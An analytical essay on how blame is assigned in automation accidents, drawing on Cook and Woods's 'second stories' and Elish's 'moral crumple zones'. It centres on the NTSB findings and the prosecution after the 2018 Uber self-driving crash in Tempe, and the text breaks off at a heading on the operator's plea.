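# First and second stories in the 2018 Uber self-driving death and other automation accidents

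## Two ways to explain an accident, and why operators get the blame

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car that Uber was developing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat and was responsible for watching the automation and taking over in an emergency.

The short explanation of a death like this is that the operator did not brake in time. A longer explanation includes that fact and also covers how the job, the car and the company made the failure likely.

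The usual names for the two kinds of explanation come from medicine. *A Tale of Two Stories* (Cook, Woods and Miller, 1998) reports on a December 1997 workshop where about twenty researchers on human performance met a similar number of leaders from American health care. It calls an account a "first story" if it stops at a simple cause, usually an error by the person closest in time and space to the harm. A "second story" starts from that error and explains which features of the wider system made it likely or harmful.

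They mainly argue that an investigation can reasonably begin with "human error" but shouldn't end there. They accept that people make mistakes, but say that an accident in a complex system needs several conditions at once, each necessary and none sufficient alone, so an investigator who names only the last person's mistake gives a true account that omits most of what could be changed.

People who work directly on the hazardous process, such as pilots, nurses, surgeons and the operator in Tempe, are at the "sharp end". Managers, regulators and equipment suppliers are at the "blunt end", where they set the budgets, rules and incentives that people at the sharp end work under. Their demands often conflict, such as when they want both more output and fewer failures. Cook and Woods also point out that complex systems produce far more chances of failure than actual accidents, mostly because people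 at the sharp end notice trouble and fix it.

In one of their medical examples, computerised pumps gave patients the wrong amount of a drug during several operations, and everyone blamed operator error. The reports in the government's tracking system contained little more than notes that a user had complained and nobody could reproduce the problem. Researchers then watched the pumps in use, analysed the controls and designed a better interface. They found that under much the same conditions as in the incidents, the pump did not show the doctor what it was doing, and that designers might fix this without changing the mechanism.

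Cook and Woods argued that people stop at the first story largely because of hindsight bias. In the typical experiment, two groups of judges get the same account of somebody's decisions with different endings. Those told that it ended badly call the performance flawed, while the others call it acceptable. Warning judges about the bias does not remove it. Accident investigators always know that the outcome was bad, and they know which of the many signals turned out to matter. The bias should distort judgements about managers too, since a skipped test or a trimmed budget also looks reckless once somebody has died.

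### The wrong leg

In February 1995 a surgeon in Tampa, Florida, amputated the wrong leg of a 52-year-old patient named Willie King. The first story is little more than that, and the remedy that follows from it is to punish the surgeon and tell other surgeons to be careful. Good Morning America reported a six-month suspension and a $10,000 fine. Cook and Woods instead describe the penalty as a revoked licence, and they read it as the regulators' attempt to "send a message".

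Their own explanation starts with the symmetry of the human body, which creates a risk of choosing the wrong side in any operation on a paired limb or organ. Hospitals know this and have checks against it. The useful questions are why all the checks failed in this case and what pressures had stopped the hospital from maintaining them.

Cook and Woods don't answer that question, because the published accounts were too thin, but testimony at the surgeon's licence hearing partly answers it. According to Deseret News' *Florida doctor faces hearing over amputation of wrong leg*, the operating-room blackboard, the schedule and the hospital computer all listed the wrong leg. Staff had sterilised and draped it before the surgeon came in. Both legs were severely diseased, which the defence offered as a reason the surgeon noticed nothing wrong. The surgeon was trying to get his licence back, so this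 account calls for some caution. The three records may also have repeated a single original mistake, in which case they amounted to only one check.

The American Medical Association made a similar argument. In a letter quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1995), its executive vice president wrote that human errors are inevitable and that hospitals should have systems to make this kind of error "virtually impossible".

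On this view the remedy is a procedure that catches the mistake whoever makes it. Under the Universal Protocol used in American hospitals, the surgeon marks the correct limb beforehand and the whole team stops for a "time out" to confirm the operation. This helps, but mistakes still happen. Jacott and O'Leary (2004), in *Mark My Limb*, discuss a case in which the team did both, but after they turned the patient face down, a nurse scrubbed the wrong leg. The anaesthetist felt that something was off, checked the chart and stopped the operation, an example of what Cook and Woods describe as people at the sharp end creating safety.

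The Tampa surgeon later put a catheter into the shoulder of an 89-year-old woman whose roommate was supposed to have the procedure, and Florida revoked his licence, according to *Barred physician operated on wrong patient* (1998). Cook and Woods, who heard of this before they went to print, saw "glimmers" of a second story here too. They may be right, since two patients in one room are easy to confuse and this patient could not speak. But two such errors within a few years are also some evidence about the surgeon, which an investigator who always looks past the individual would miss.

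### Elish's moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones*, by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), is instead about who gets blamed. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's "moral crumple zone" is a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had limited control over it. Blaming that person protects the technology's reputation, and this can happen without anyone planning it.

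Elish begins by arguing that many people share control of an automated system, including the engineers who wrote the software, the designers of the display, the managers who decided what to maintain and the regulators who allowed it. The operator controls whatever these people have left open. Yet people still look for one person to hold responsible, as they did before automation. Elish points to an American aviation rule, unchanged for decades, that makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and gives the pilot final authority over it, however much of the flying a computer does.

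Certification further narrows the search for a cause. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Research on human factors (how people work with machines) has found that people are bad at such handovers, because their attention drifts and their skills fade while the automation does the work. But certification doesn't cover the handover itself. If the handover fails, the software has still met its standard, so the pilot is the only part of the system left to blame. Journalists and official report writers need a cause, and the nearest operator is the easiest one to describe.

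Elish's main example is Three Mile Island, the nuclear plant in Pennsylvania where part of a reactor core melted on 28 March 1979. At about four in the morning, two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water that removed heat from the reactor's primary cooling circuit. The reactor shut itself down and backup systems started, as designed. Then a relief valve opened to release pressure and jammed open, and cooling water drained out through it. Replacement water could not get through because somebody had left a valve closed after a routine test two days earlier.

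The control room made this very hard to see. No indicator showed the position of the closed valve, and the operators had to infer the amount of cooling water from an auxiliary tank that stayed full throughout. With alarms sounding, they concluded that the system had too much water and shut off the remaining emergency pumps. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of the core melted.

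Elish agrees that the operators made the accident much worse, but she argues that they decided wrongly because they had wrong information, and that people higher up were partly responsible for this. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with the clogged pipe and had kept the reactor running. They had also told workers to take shortcuts when testing valves, to save time and money.

The newspapers mostly told the first story. On 11 April one paper blamed the accident "primarily on human error" in a front-page headline. A month later the Associated Press ran a story headlined "Human Error Cited in 3-Mile Accident", in which the reporter mentioned only at the end that the plant's design had made it hard to control. Elish finds the same emphasis in the report of John Kemeny's presidential commission. The commissioners wrote that the equipment was good enough that, "except for human failures",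 the accident would have been "a minor incident".

That quotation is fair but leaves out part of what the commission found. The commissioners also called the underlying problems systemic, as Elish acknowledges. They traced the operators' actions to poor training, unclear procedures, the design of the control room and a failure to learn from earlier incidents, and they held the utility, its suppliers and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission responsible for these. GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), a review by Congress's auditors, covered eight investigations of the accident. Within eighteen months of the accident, most of the investigators had settled on a second story, in which a combination of causes was to blame. The regulator had known about many of the deficiencies for some time.

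Elish has better evidence that this mattered little outside expert circles. In a television documentary twenty years later, a prominent local journalist still said that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left it alone. A few headlines and a documentary show that some people were still telling the first story long after investigators had given a more complicated account, but they don't measure public opinion.

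Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the pitot tubes, the sensors that measure airspeed, and the automation returned control to the crew. One of the pilots pulled the nose up into a stall, and the crew never recovered. French investigators cited the system's feedback and the crew's training as well as the crew's responses, but American news outlets led with the pilots. CNN waited until the second half of its story to mention that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the tubes.

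But on 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter over the AF447 crash and held them "solely and entirely responsible", as reported in Airways' *Air France, Airbus found guilty in AF447 crash*. Both companies said they would appeal, according to Newsday (2026). The verdict is compatible with Elish's prediction that moral crumple zones tend to form in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised accident, since it came seventeen years after the crash. It would contradict the broader claim that operators always end up with the blame, which she does not make.

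Elish also gives a counterexample. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. If a technician typed a certain series of commands quickly, the machine delivered a dose but displayed an error suggesting that it had not. The press blamed the computer. Elish says this was partly because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also had no way to know that anything was wrong, apart from patients who said they were in pain. At Three Mile Island and on Flight 447, the operators could see that something was wrong, which made it easier to say that they should have dealt with it.

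In the last part of the paper, Elish asks whether self-driving cars will create moral crumple zones and answers "Probably." Her remarks on the Tempe crash rest on early information, because the paper came out in March 2019, when the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, had issued only a preliminary report. She questions whether a person could reasonably do the operator's job. She also describes a 2015 proposal by Tesla to have the driver approve each automatic lane change with the turn signal, which would make the driver responsible for a manoeuvre the car performed. Google's engineers, by contrast, had decided that they could not solve the problem of handing control back to the driver, and stopped designing cars that relied on drivers taking over.

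Elish's most speculative example concerns the drivers of other cars. Google blamed human drivers for all but one of its test cars' accidents between 2015 and 2017, yet a surprising number of those accidents were rear-end collisions. Elish suggests that the test cars may have driven more cautiously than the drivers behind them expected, which would make those drivers the crumple zone. The idea is appealing, but she has no data to test it.

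### Learning, blaming and where to stop

Cook and Woods ask what people can learn from an accident, while Elish asks who bears responsibility for it and whether that person had enough control to deserve it. Many discussions of automation accidents conflate these two ideas.

An accident can have a rich second story without its operator being a moral crumple zone. Other people's mistakes made the Tampa surgeon's error more likely, but he was holding the instruments and could have checked the chart, and no machine had made the decision for him. The Therac-25 technicians were not moral crumple zones either, because although they had very little control, the blame went elsewhere. To call someone a moral crumple zone, one has to show both that the person was blamed and that the person could not have done much to prevent the harm. A list of design flaws and bad management decisions does not establish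 the second part, because the operator might still have been able to prevent the accident.

A sceptic can object that the search for deeper causes never ends. Managers neglect a pipe because of the budget, owners set the budget because of the market, and the regulator goes easy on them because politicians want cheap power. If the search goes far enough, the cause of every accident is society, an explanation nobody can use. The sceptic can also make a moral objection that if every person's failure has a cause further up, nobody is ever responsible, including the executives whom the second story was supposed to expose.

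Cook and Woods warn that many investigations end too early, but they don't give a rule for when to stop. Their aim of finding weaknesses so that people can fix them suggests that an investigator can stop on reaching a condition that contributed to the accident, could contribute to others, and is within somebody's power to change. The drug pump's confusing interface meets this test, but "economic pressure" doesn't until somebody names the decision through which it contributed.

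This works fairly well for learning from accidents but much less well for assigning blame, because a flaw that is easy to fix today may be one that nobody could have been expected to notice beforehand. Elish would base blame on control, but she doesn't say how to measure it or where the engineer's agency ends and the operator's begins.

French judges have disagreed on the same question over Flight 447. Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, as Airbus (2026) pointed out after its conviction. In 2023 a lower court found that Airbus and Air France had made errors of "imprudence" but saw "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). The appeal judges then found both companies guilty and fined each €225,000, the maximum. A criminal court can rule only on the defendants before it, so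 its account had to be somewhat narrow. Still, the phrase "solely and entirely responsible" resembles a first story that blames two companies instead of the pilots.

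## What federal investigators found about the Tempe crash

American investigators had more freedom in Tempe than the French judges had in the Flight 447 case. The NTSB looks for causes and recommends changes but does not assign fault or blame, so it could examine anyone whose decisions mattered. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019) covers Uber's software and management and Arizona's rules, as well as the operator.

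The car was a Volvo XC90, an SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an experimental automated driving system (ADS). The ADS did all the driving on routes that Uber had mapped. On the night of the crash, it had been driving for about 19 minutes, and the car was heading north on Mill Avenue at about 45 mph, the speed limit. Herzberg, who was 49, was crossing from the left with her bicycle where there was no crosswalk. The car hit her at 9:58 p.m., and she died at the scene.

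The car's data and the cabin video give the following sequence.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 44 | The operator looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects Herzberg; the ADS labels her a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | New label: "other", standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 44.8 to 44.7 | The label switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
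| 2.6 | 44.6 | New label: bicycle |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | "Other" again, now partly in the car's lane; the ADS plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle again, fully in the car's path; the ADS recognises an emergency |
| About 1 | 43 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | An alert sounds and the ADS plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator turns the wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

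### How the software lost track of Herzberg

The ADS combined data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It labelled each object, then predicted its path from its earlier positions (its tracking history) and the usual goal of objects with that label. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the tracking history and treated the object as new.

This made the changing labels much more harmful than they look in the table. The ADS assigned no goal to an "other" object, so it assumed the object would stay where it was. When the "vehicle" or "bicycle" label lasted long enough, the ADS predicted the object would travel along the left lane, beside the car. Neither prediction put Herzberg in the car's way. Her successive positions would have shown somebody walking steadily across the road, but the software kept discarding them.

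The designers had also not programmed the ADS to assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. The ADS could still predict such a crossing from a person's measured movement, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

Uber knew that people cross in the middle of the block. It trained its operators with motorised dummies that simulated jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely met real ones. Yet the company's software did not account for them. The NTSB accepted that an experimental system will misidentify things, but criticised Uber for having too few safeguards to catch the mistakes.

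### Why the car did not brake

The phrase "disabled braking" can refer to either of two separate facts about this car.

The XC90 came from the factory with a forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking (AEB), both able to detect pedestrians and cyclists. They worked when a person drove but switched off whenever the ADS was engaged. Uber and Volvo gave two reasons for this. Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, so each system might misread the other's signals, and the brake module could not prioritize between the two systems' commands if both sent one to brake.

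Volvo later simulated what its equipment would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and automatic emergency braking would have started 1.4 seconds before. Without driver input, the simulated car missed her in 17 of the variations because it slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at under 10 mph.

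Volvo's analysis assumed ideal sensors, and the company had an interest in the result. The pedestrian function also had an upper limit of 43 mph, about the car's speed at the time. But a test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, provides some outside support. Thatcham re-enacted the crash on a closed course with the same model and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

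Uber's automated driving system (ADS) could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), about three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road. It could increase its braking by no more than 5 m/s² each second, a limit on jerk. If avoiding a collision required more braking than these limits allowed, the ADS began "action suppression", a one-second period in which it withheld braking while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber added the delay to prevent violent braking for false alarms. The ADS did not alert the operator when the delay began.

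If the danger remained after that second, the ADS braked hard only if doing so within its limits would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even if braking hard would have made the crash less severe.

A rough calculation made for this report, using speeds from the car's data, shows how much the lost second mattered. When the ADS recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 m/s) and was about 22.3 metres from the point of impact. Stopping in that distance would have required a deceleration of 19.3² ÷ (2 × 22.3), or about 8.4 m/s², which is above Uber's limit of 7 m/s². Braking immediately at that limit would have reduced the impact speed to √(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3), which is 7.8 m/s or about 17 mph. A pedestrian is far more likely to survive an impact at that speed than at 39 mph.

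But under the jerk limit, the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s². It would have hit Herzberg after about 1.24 seconds, still going about 35 mph, so Uber's own limits would have cancelled most of the benefit of the extra second.

The ADS would not have braked hard even then, because it could no longer avoid the collision within its limits. If Uber had removed action suppression and changed nothing else, the alert and the gradual slowdown would have come one second earlier, at roughly the moment the operator looked up anyway. Suppression alone therefore does not explain the death. When suppression began, the ADS had already been detecting Herzberg for 4.4 seconds without predicting that she would walk in front of the car.

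### The operator's attention

The cabin video shows the operator looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. On the previous lap, on the same stretch of Mill Avenue, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. Records from a streaming service show that her account was playing a television programme throughout the trip, although there was later a dispute about which phone she was looking at. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet on which operators reported events, but the tablet recorded no input from her in the last 19 minutes.

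The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to brake. The 4-second figure starts from the radar's first detection, and the 2-second figure starts 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car came out of a curve and Herzberg was entering the lane beside it.

This estimate is probably a little low. The investigators seem to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds a full stop takes from the time left before impact, but a braking car covers less ground in that time than one that keeps its speed. By the author's arithmetic, an operator leaving the curve could have waited about 2.6 seconds before braking fully and still stopped in time.

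It also matters whether the operator could have seen Herzberg in the dark. The car's video shows Herzberg only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same hour found that people could see considerably better than the video suggests. In a police test four days after the crash, an officer driving the same car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. That officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so the test is better evidence about the street lighting than about an ordinary driver's reactions.

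All this concerns what an attentive person could have done, but the research that the NTSB cites suggests that people struggle to stay attentive in such a job. Automation complacency is a decline in performance caused by monitoring an automated system too little. Researchers have found it in simulated industrial plants, air traffic control and aviation crashes, and the NTSB found it in the grounding of a passenger ship. It gets worse as the system becomes more reliable, because a person who has seen nothing go wrong for weeks stops expecting a failure. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the operator had completed it 73 times with the ADS in control.

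The NTSB called the operator's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Complacency explains why looking away felt safe, but not everything she did was an involuntary lapse. She put her phone in the console while the car was in the garage, and the NTSB described her 26.5-second glance as deliberate.

### Staffing and supervision at Uber

When the operator began her training in 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. The driver watched the road, and a passenger in the next seat noted unusual events on a laptop. In September and October of that year, Uber gave both jobs to one person. It had installed the tablet, which made the notes easier to take, and it wanted to run more cars. The NTSB pointed out that this removed a second observer, whose presence had also reminded the driver to do the job. The remaining operator also sometimes had to look away from the road to use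 the tablet.

Uber had a camera in every cabin but rarely reviewed the recordings, and when it did, it was usually because someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine, although its own rules made phone use while driving a cause for dismissal. Uber kept no count of the checks, so it is impossible to work out from these cases how common phone use was, but managers had evidence before the crash that the ban was not enough.

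The investigators found no sign that anyone at Uber had reviewed this operator's videos. Her supervisors had never disciplined her, and she had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

The Advanced Technologies Group employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also did the safety manager's job. Uber had a drug-testing policy but, as with other rules it had written, didn't enforce it. The company never tested this operator, even after the crash. Drugs do not seem to have affected her, since a police specialist who examined her at the scene saw no grounds for a test.

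Arizona required very little of companies testing automated cars. Under a 2015 executive order, they could test without applying to anyone, as long as a person could direct the car if necessary. A new order, issued less than three weeks before the crash, required a written statement from companies that tested cars with nobody inside. Uber always had an operator inside, so it did not submit one. Like Uber's software designers, the state was relying on that operator.

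California, by contrast, required a permit and specialised operator training. The federal government had no standards for automated driving systems, and NHTSA, the agency that sets vehicle safety standards, only invited developers to publish assessments of their own safety. Sixteen developers had done so by late 2019, while 62 held testing permits in California alone.

### The probable cause

The NTSB's formal statement begins with the probable cause, which was the operator's failure "to monitor the driving environment" and the automated driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. The contributing factors include Uber's weak risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". The last factors listed are Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there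 while impaired by drugs.

The report opens with the first story in its opening sentence, but the rest is mostly about the second. Two of the 19 findings concern the operator's inattention and eleven concern Uber. All six recommendations went to organisations.

Even Herzberg's part in the crash has a second story, which the NTSB recorded but left out of its statement of cause. Blood tests found a high level of methamphetamine, and signs on the median directed people to the crosswalk 380 feet away. But the median also had a decorative brick design that looked like a footpath leading to the road. The city replaced it with rocks after the crash.

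In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green is astonished that the NTSB explained at length that people are bad at monitoring reliable machines, then named the person doing the monitoring as the probable cause. Green suspects that investigators use "probable cause" as a technical term for whatever happened last before the harm, and "contributing factor" for what came earlier. That would explain why the NTSB named the operator as the probable cause, but it does not define the terms, and Green notes that Herzberg's crossing happened just as late as the operator's glance. Green is less persuasive in treating the operator's behaviour as inevitable. Nobody can concentrate fully for 73 laps, but that doesn't mean anyone in that seat would have been streaming a television show.

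Board members emphasized Uber's role more in their individual statements. Chairman Robert Sumwalt called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by the company, Heavy Duty Trucking reported. Vice Chairman Bruce Landsberg agreed with the findings but refused to call the crash an accident. He wrote in a separate statement that the events were "predictable except for the exact time and place". He blamed complacency for both the operator's behaviour and Uber's decision to remove the second person, which the company made when the tests seemed to be going well.

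Managers could have foreseen this type of crash. Uber was already training people for jaywalkers and had caught operators on their phones, and the research on complacency was decades old. What Cook and Woods reported about hindsight is a reason to be careful with the word "predictable", but all of this evidence predates the crash.

### Changes since the crash

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day, and Arizona's governor suspended its testing there a week later. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two people in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also set up a separate safety department under an experienced manager.

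Uber's engineers removed action suppression and let the ADS brake hard to make a crash less severe. They raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³, which would have cut the impact speed to about 23 mph in the calculation above. The software now kept an object's tracking history when its label changed, and it allowed for people crossing anywhere. Volvo's warning and AEB stayed on during automated driving, because Uber had moved its own radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which braking command should take priority. Within nine months, Uber had solved both problems it had given as reasons for switching Volvo's systems off.

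Uber ran the crash data through its September 2018 software and reported that the car would have identified Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. This was the company's own simulation of a case its engineers had studied closely. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber had planned some of its technical and operational changes before the crash.

The NTSB recommended that Uber finish building a safety management system, a formal process for finding and controlling risks across the company. It closed this recommendation with the rare rating "Exceeds Recommended Action", according to an interview with Sumwalt published by Aurora (2021), which had by then bought Uber's self-driving unit. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* gives the closing date as April 2024, probably a mistake for April 2021, since the interview appeared in June 2021.

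Regulators have done much less. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA make the voluntary safety assessments mandatory and evaluate them. NHTSA (2020) declined, arguing that developers did not agree on how to judge such information and that a voluntary approach would improve transparency and safety most quickly. It asked the NTSB to rate this response as acceptable, but the NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, a web page updated in April 2026, lists both recommendations as "Open – Unacceptable Response".

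The NTSB recommended that Arizona require developers to apply before testing, with a plan for managing inattentive operators, and that it have experts review the applications. More than six years later, the same page lists both recommendations as "Open – Await Response".

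## How the Tempe operator came to be held responsible

In the first days after the crash that killed Herzberg, the police mostly suggested that she was at fault. The NTSB later attributed her death to a company, a state agency and two individuals. Prosecutors charged only the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, and did so almost two and a half years after the crash.

### The police chief and the video

On 19 March 2018, the day after the crash, Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, told the San Francisco Chronicle that it would have been "difficult to avoid this collision in any kind of mode", human or automated, because Herzberg "came from the shadows right into the roadway". Moir had watched footage from the car's outside cameras. Fortune (2018) repeated her remarks and wrote that the footage might shift the blame to Herzberg. Elish quotes another part of the interview, in which Moir suspected that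 "the Uber would likely not be at fault" but did not rule out charges against the backup driver.

As Phoenix New Times reported that month, Moir also said Vasquez had told officers that it was "like a flash" and that she first noticed the collision when she heard it. The second statement is hard to reconcile with the car's data, since she looked up about a second before the impact and had just begun to steer.

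Moir then told the Arizona Republic that the crash was "unavoidable", though her department's investigation had barely started. News outlets around the world repeated the claim. In Phoenix New Times' *Tempe Police Chief Regrets Premature Blabbing About Self-Driving Uber Crash*, published that July, she complained that the Chronicle had taken her quotes out of context, but agreed that she had used the word "unavoidable" and said perhaps she should have worded it differently.

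The public soon saw the footage too. In one clip, Vasquez looks down, then up, and gasps. In the other, the road is almost black until about two seconds before the impact, when Herzberg's shoes appear, followed by the wheel rims of her bicycle. Anyone who saw only the second clip would probably have agreed with Moir.

But the clip made the road look much darker than the NTSB found it to be, partly because of the camera's lens and resolution. Five of the six streetlights near the site were working when officers arrived, and investigators concluded that the lights were bright enough for the operator to notice somebody crossing. Nothing blocked her view of Herzberg from the first radar detection, about 350 feet away, until the impact. Herzberg was still not easy to see, because she wore a dark coat, her bicycle had no side reflectors and its small headlight pointed across the road.

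Moir told a first story about the victim, whereas Elish's theory predicts that the operator will be blamed. Moir's story cleared the operator only if nobody could have avoided the crash. Once detectives decided that an attentive person could have stopped, the operator became the obvious person to blame.

### Police and prosecutors choose whom to charge

Tempe police called the crash "entirely avoidable" in a report released on 21 June 2018, and they asked prosecutors to charge Vasquez with manslaughter. She had told officers that her phone was in the car but she had not been using it. Detectives then got records showing that her personal phone had been streaming *The Voice*, a television talent show, up to the minute of the crash.

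A retired officer had worried publicly that Moir's remarks would push the detectives towards her conclusion, but they did not. Visual Expert, the website of Marc Green, who also criticised the NTSB's probable cause, argues that the detectives ignored the evidence that people supervising a self-driving car perform much worse than people driving an ordinary one. On this view, they worked out in their report what an alert driver could have done, without asking how likely anyone in Vasquez's seat was to be alert.

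The decision about charges first fell to the Maricopa County Attorney's Office, which covers Tempe. It handed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County because the Maricopa office had once taken part in a public safety campaign with Uber, according to Jones Day's *Arizona County Attorney Finds Uber Not Criminally Responsible In Autonomous Vehicle Crash* (2019).

Yavapai's county attorney, Sheila Polk, answered in a short letter dated 4 March 2019 that, after a "very thorough review", her office saw "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (Polk, 2019). She gave no reasons, so it's unclear whether she thought Uber had behaved acceptably, the law on corporate crime did not cover what it had done, or the evidence was too weak.

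Polk did not clear Vasquez. She wrote that the collision video probably did not show events accurately, and recommended that an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen". This was bad for Vasquez because the video's darkness was some of the best evidence in her favour.

Once Polk cleared Uber, Maricopa no longer had a conflict of interest, so she sent the case back. The office that had stepped aside because of its ties to Uber then decided whether to charge Uber's employee. This looks awkward, although Polk's letter contains no evidence that the ties influenced anyone.

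Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, told Wamsley in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* that the letter "doesn't exonerate Uber". Wamsley also noted that the government could still pursue individual managers or employees.

Polk cleared Uber eight months before the NTSB published its final report, which described the company's failures at length. Maricopa prosecutors took Vasquez's case to a grand jury in August 2020, nine months after that report, so they had the second story available when they sought an indictment of the operator alone. They could point out that the report named her inattention as the probable cause, although the NTSB does not decide legal fault.

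The operator was charged with negligent homicide, on 15 September 2020 according to Houck's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. KTNV reported that the charge carried at least a year in prison. To convict, prosecutors would have had to show that the operator grossly deviated from the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation.

### The defence's case against the indictment

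Vasquez's lawyers, Marci Kratter and Albert Morrison, asked the court to send the case back to the grand jury. Their argument most relevant to automation concerns the phrase "in the same situation". *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause* says that prosecutors let the jurors compare Vasquez with somebody driving an ordinary car, when the jurors should have compared her with somebody monitoring an automated one.

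Driving a car and monitoring one that drives itself are different tasks, and monitoring is harder to do well for hours. But the operator might still have been held responsible if she had been compared with a reasonable person doing her job instead of an ordinary driver. A reasonable person whom a company pays to watch the road, and who knows that the car is experimental, might owe at least as much attention as an ordinary driver.

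The lawyers also say that prosecutors kept important evidence from the jurors, including NTSB findings and an Uber whistleblower's warning to police that the company would not be forthcoming. They accuse the police of handing much of the investigation to Uber, and they argue that Tempe, Arizona and Uber all wanted to avoid liability. Tempe did have a stake, since Herzberg's husband and daughter sued the city over the brick path on the median. Uber settled with her family ten days after the crash.

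Vasquez's lawyers overstate parts of their case in the motion. They claim that her conduct "barely cracked" the NTSB's top ten concerns, but the agency's findings are clearly not listed in order of importance. The first two are that factors including her licence and experience played no part in the crash, and that the emergency services arrived promptly. The lawyers also write that the NTSB blamed any inattention on Uber's "negligence". The agency found only that Uber's poor safety culture created conditions that contributed to her distraction, which is a weaker claim and doesn't rule out that her own choices also contributed.

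### What was Vasquez looking at?

The most damaging claim against Vasquez was that she had been watching television. Her lawyers denied it in a letter to the county attorney in June 2022. There are now three accounts of where her phones were and what she was looking at.

| Account | Position of the phones | What she was looking at |
|---|---|---|
| Vasquez's interview with the NTSB | Personal phone in her purse, work phone on the passenger seat | The tablet for reporting events |
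| The NTSB's conclusion | Personal phone at the bottom of the centre console | Her personal phone |
| Her lawyers' letter in 2022 | Personal phone on the passenger seat, work phone near her right knee | Messages on the work phone |

As the tablet's records show, Vasquez's own account is almost certainly wrong. The tablet was not even displaying anything that needed her input.

The lawyers Kratter and Morrison (2022) give a different explanation in *Demand For Dismissal*. They say Uber required operators to keep up with a constant stream of messages from headquarters on Slack, a workplace chat program, and that Vasquez was doing this on her work phone. *The Voice* was playing on her personal phone, but she was only listening to it through the car's speakers. They say Uber allowed this and even encouraged operators to listen to podcasts, audiobooks or shows to keep them from becoming complacent.

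They also say that anyone who watched the cabin video carefully could tell the two phones apart, because the work phone had a black case and the personal phone a bright gold one. Only the personal phone had the streaming app, so if the phone near her knee was the black one, she could not have been watching the show on it.

This account contradicts what Vasquez told the NTSB about where both phones were. People can misremember details after a fatal crash, but her lawyers offered the new explanation after the tablet's records had ruled out the old one.

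The evidence against her has gaps too. The streaming records don't show where she was looking, and the cabin camera's view didn't reach the bottom of the console. A detective told the grand jury that she had looked towards her right knee at least 166 times, sometimes smiling or laughing. This fits watching a television show somewhat better than reading work messages, although she could also have been laughing at something she heard.

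Comparing the times of the Slack messages with those of Vasquez's glances would help. The 2022 letter does not do this, but it refers to a longer analysis of the video in the earlier motion. Prosecutors replied to that motion that she could present her "alternative account" at trial, and that they did not have to give the grand jury every theory that might clear her.

Nobody seriously disputes that she was looking away from the road. In the last three minutes, seven of her downward glances lasted at least three seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9 seconds. The phone dispute is about why she looked down. If she was watching a show, she broke a safety rule for her own entertainment. If she was reading messages that Uber told her to read, the company had given her a task that conflicted with watching the road, and its managers bear much more of the responsibility.

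The lawyers' version also implies that Uber demanded something its own phone ban prohibited. This is believable because Uber enforced its policies so loosely, but it needs more evidence than the defence's claim.

### The plea

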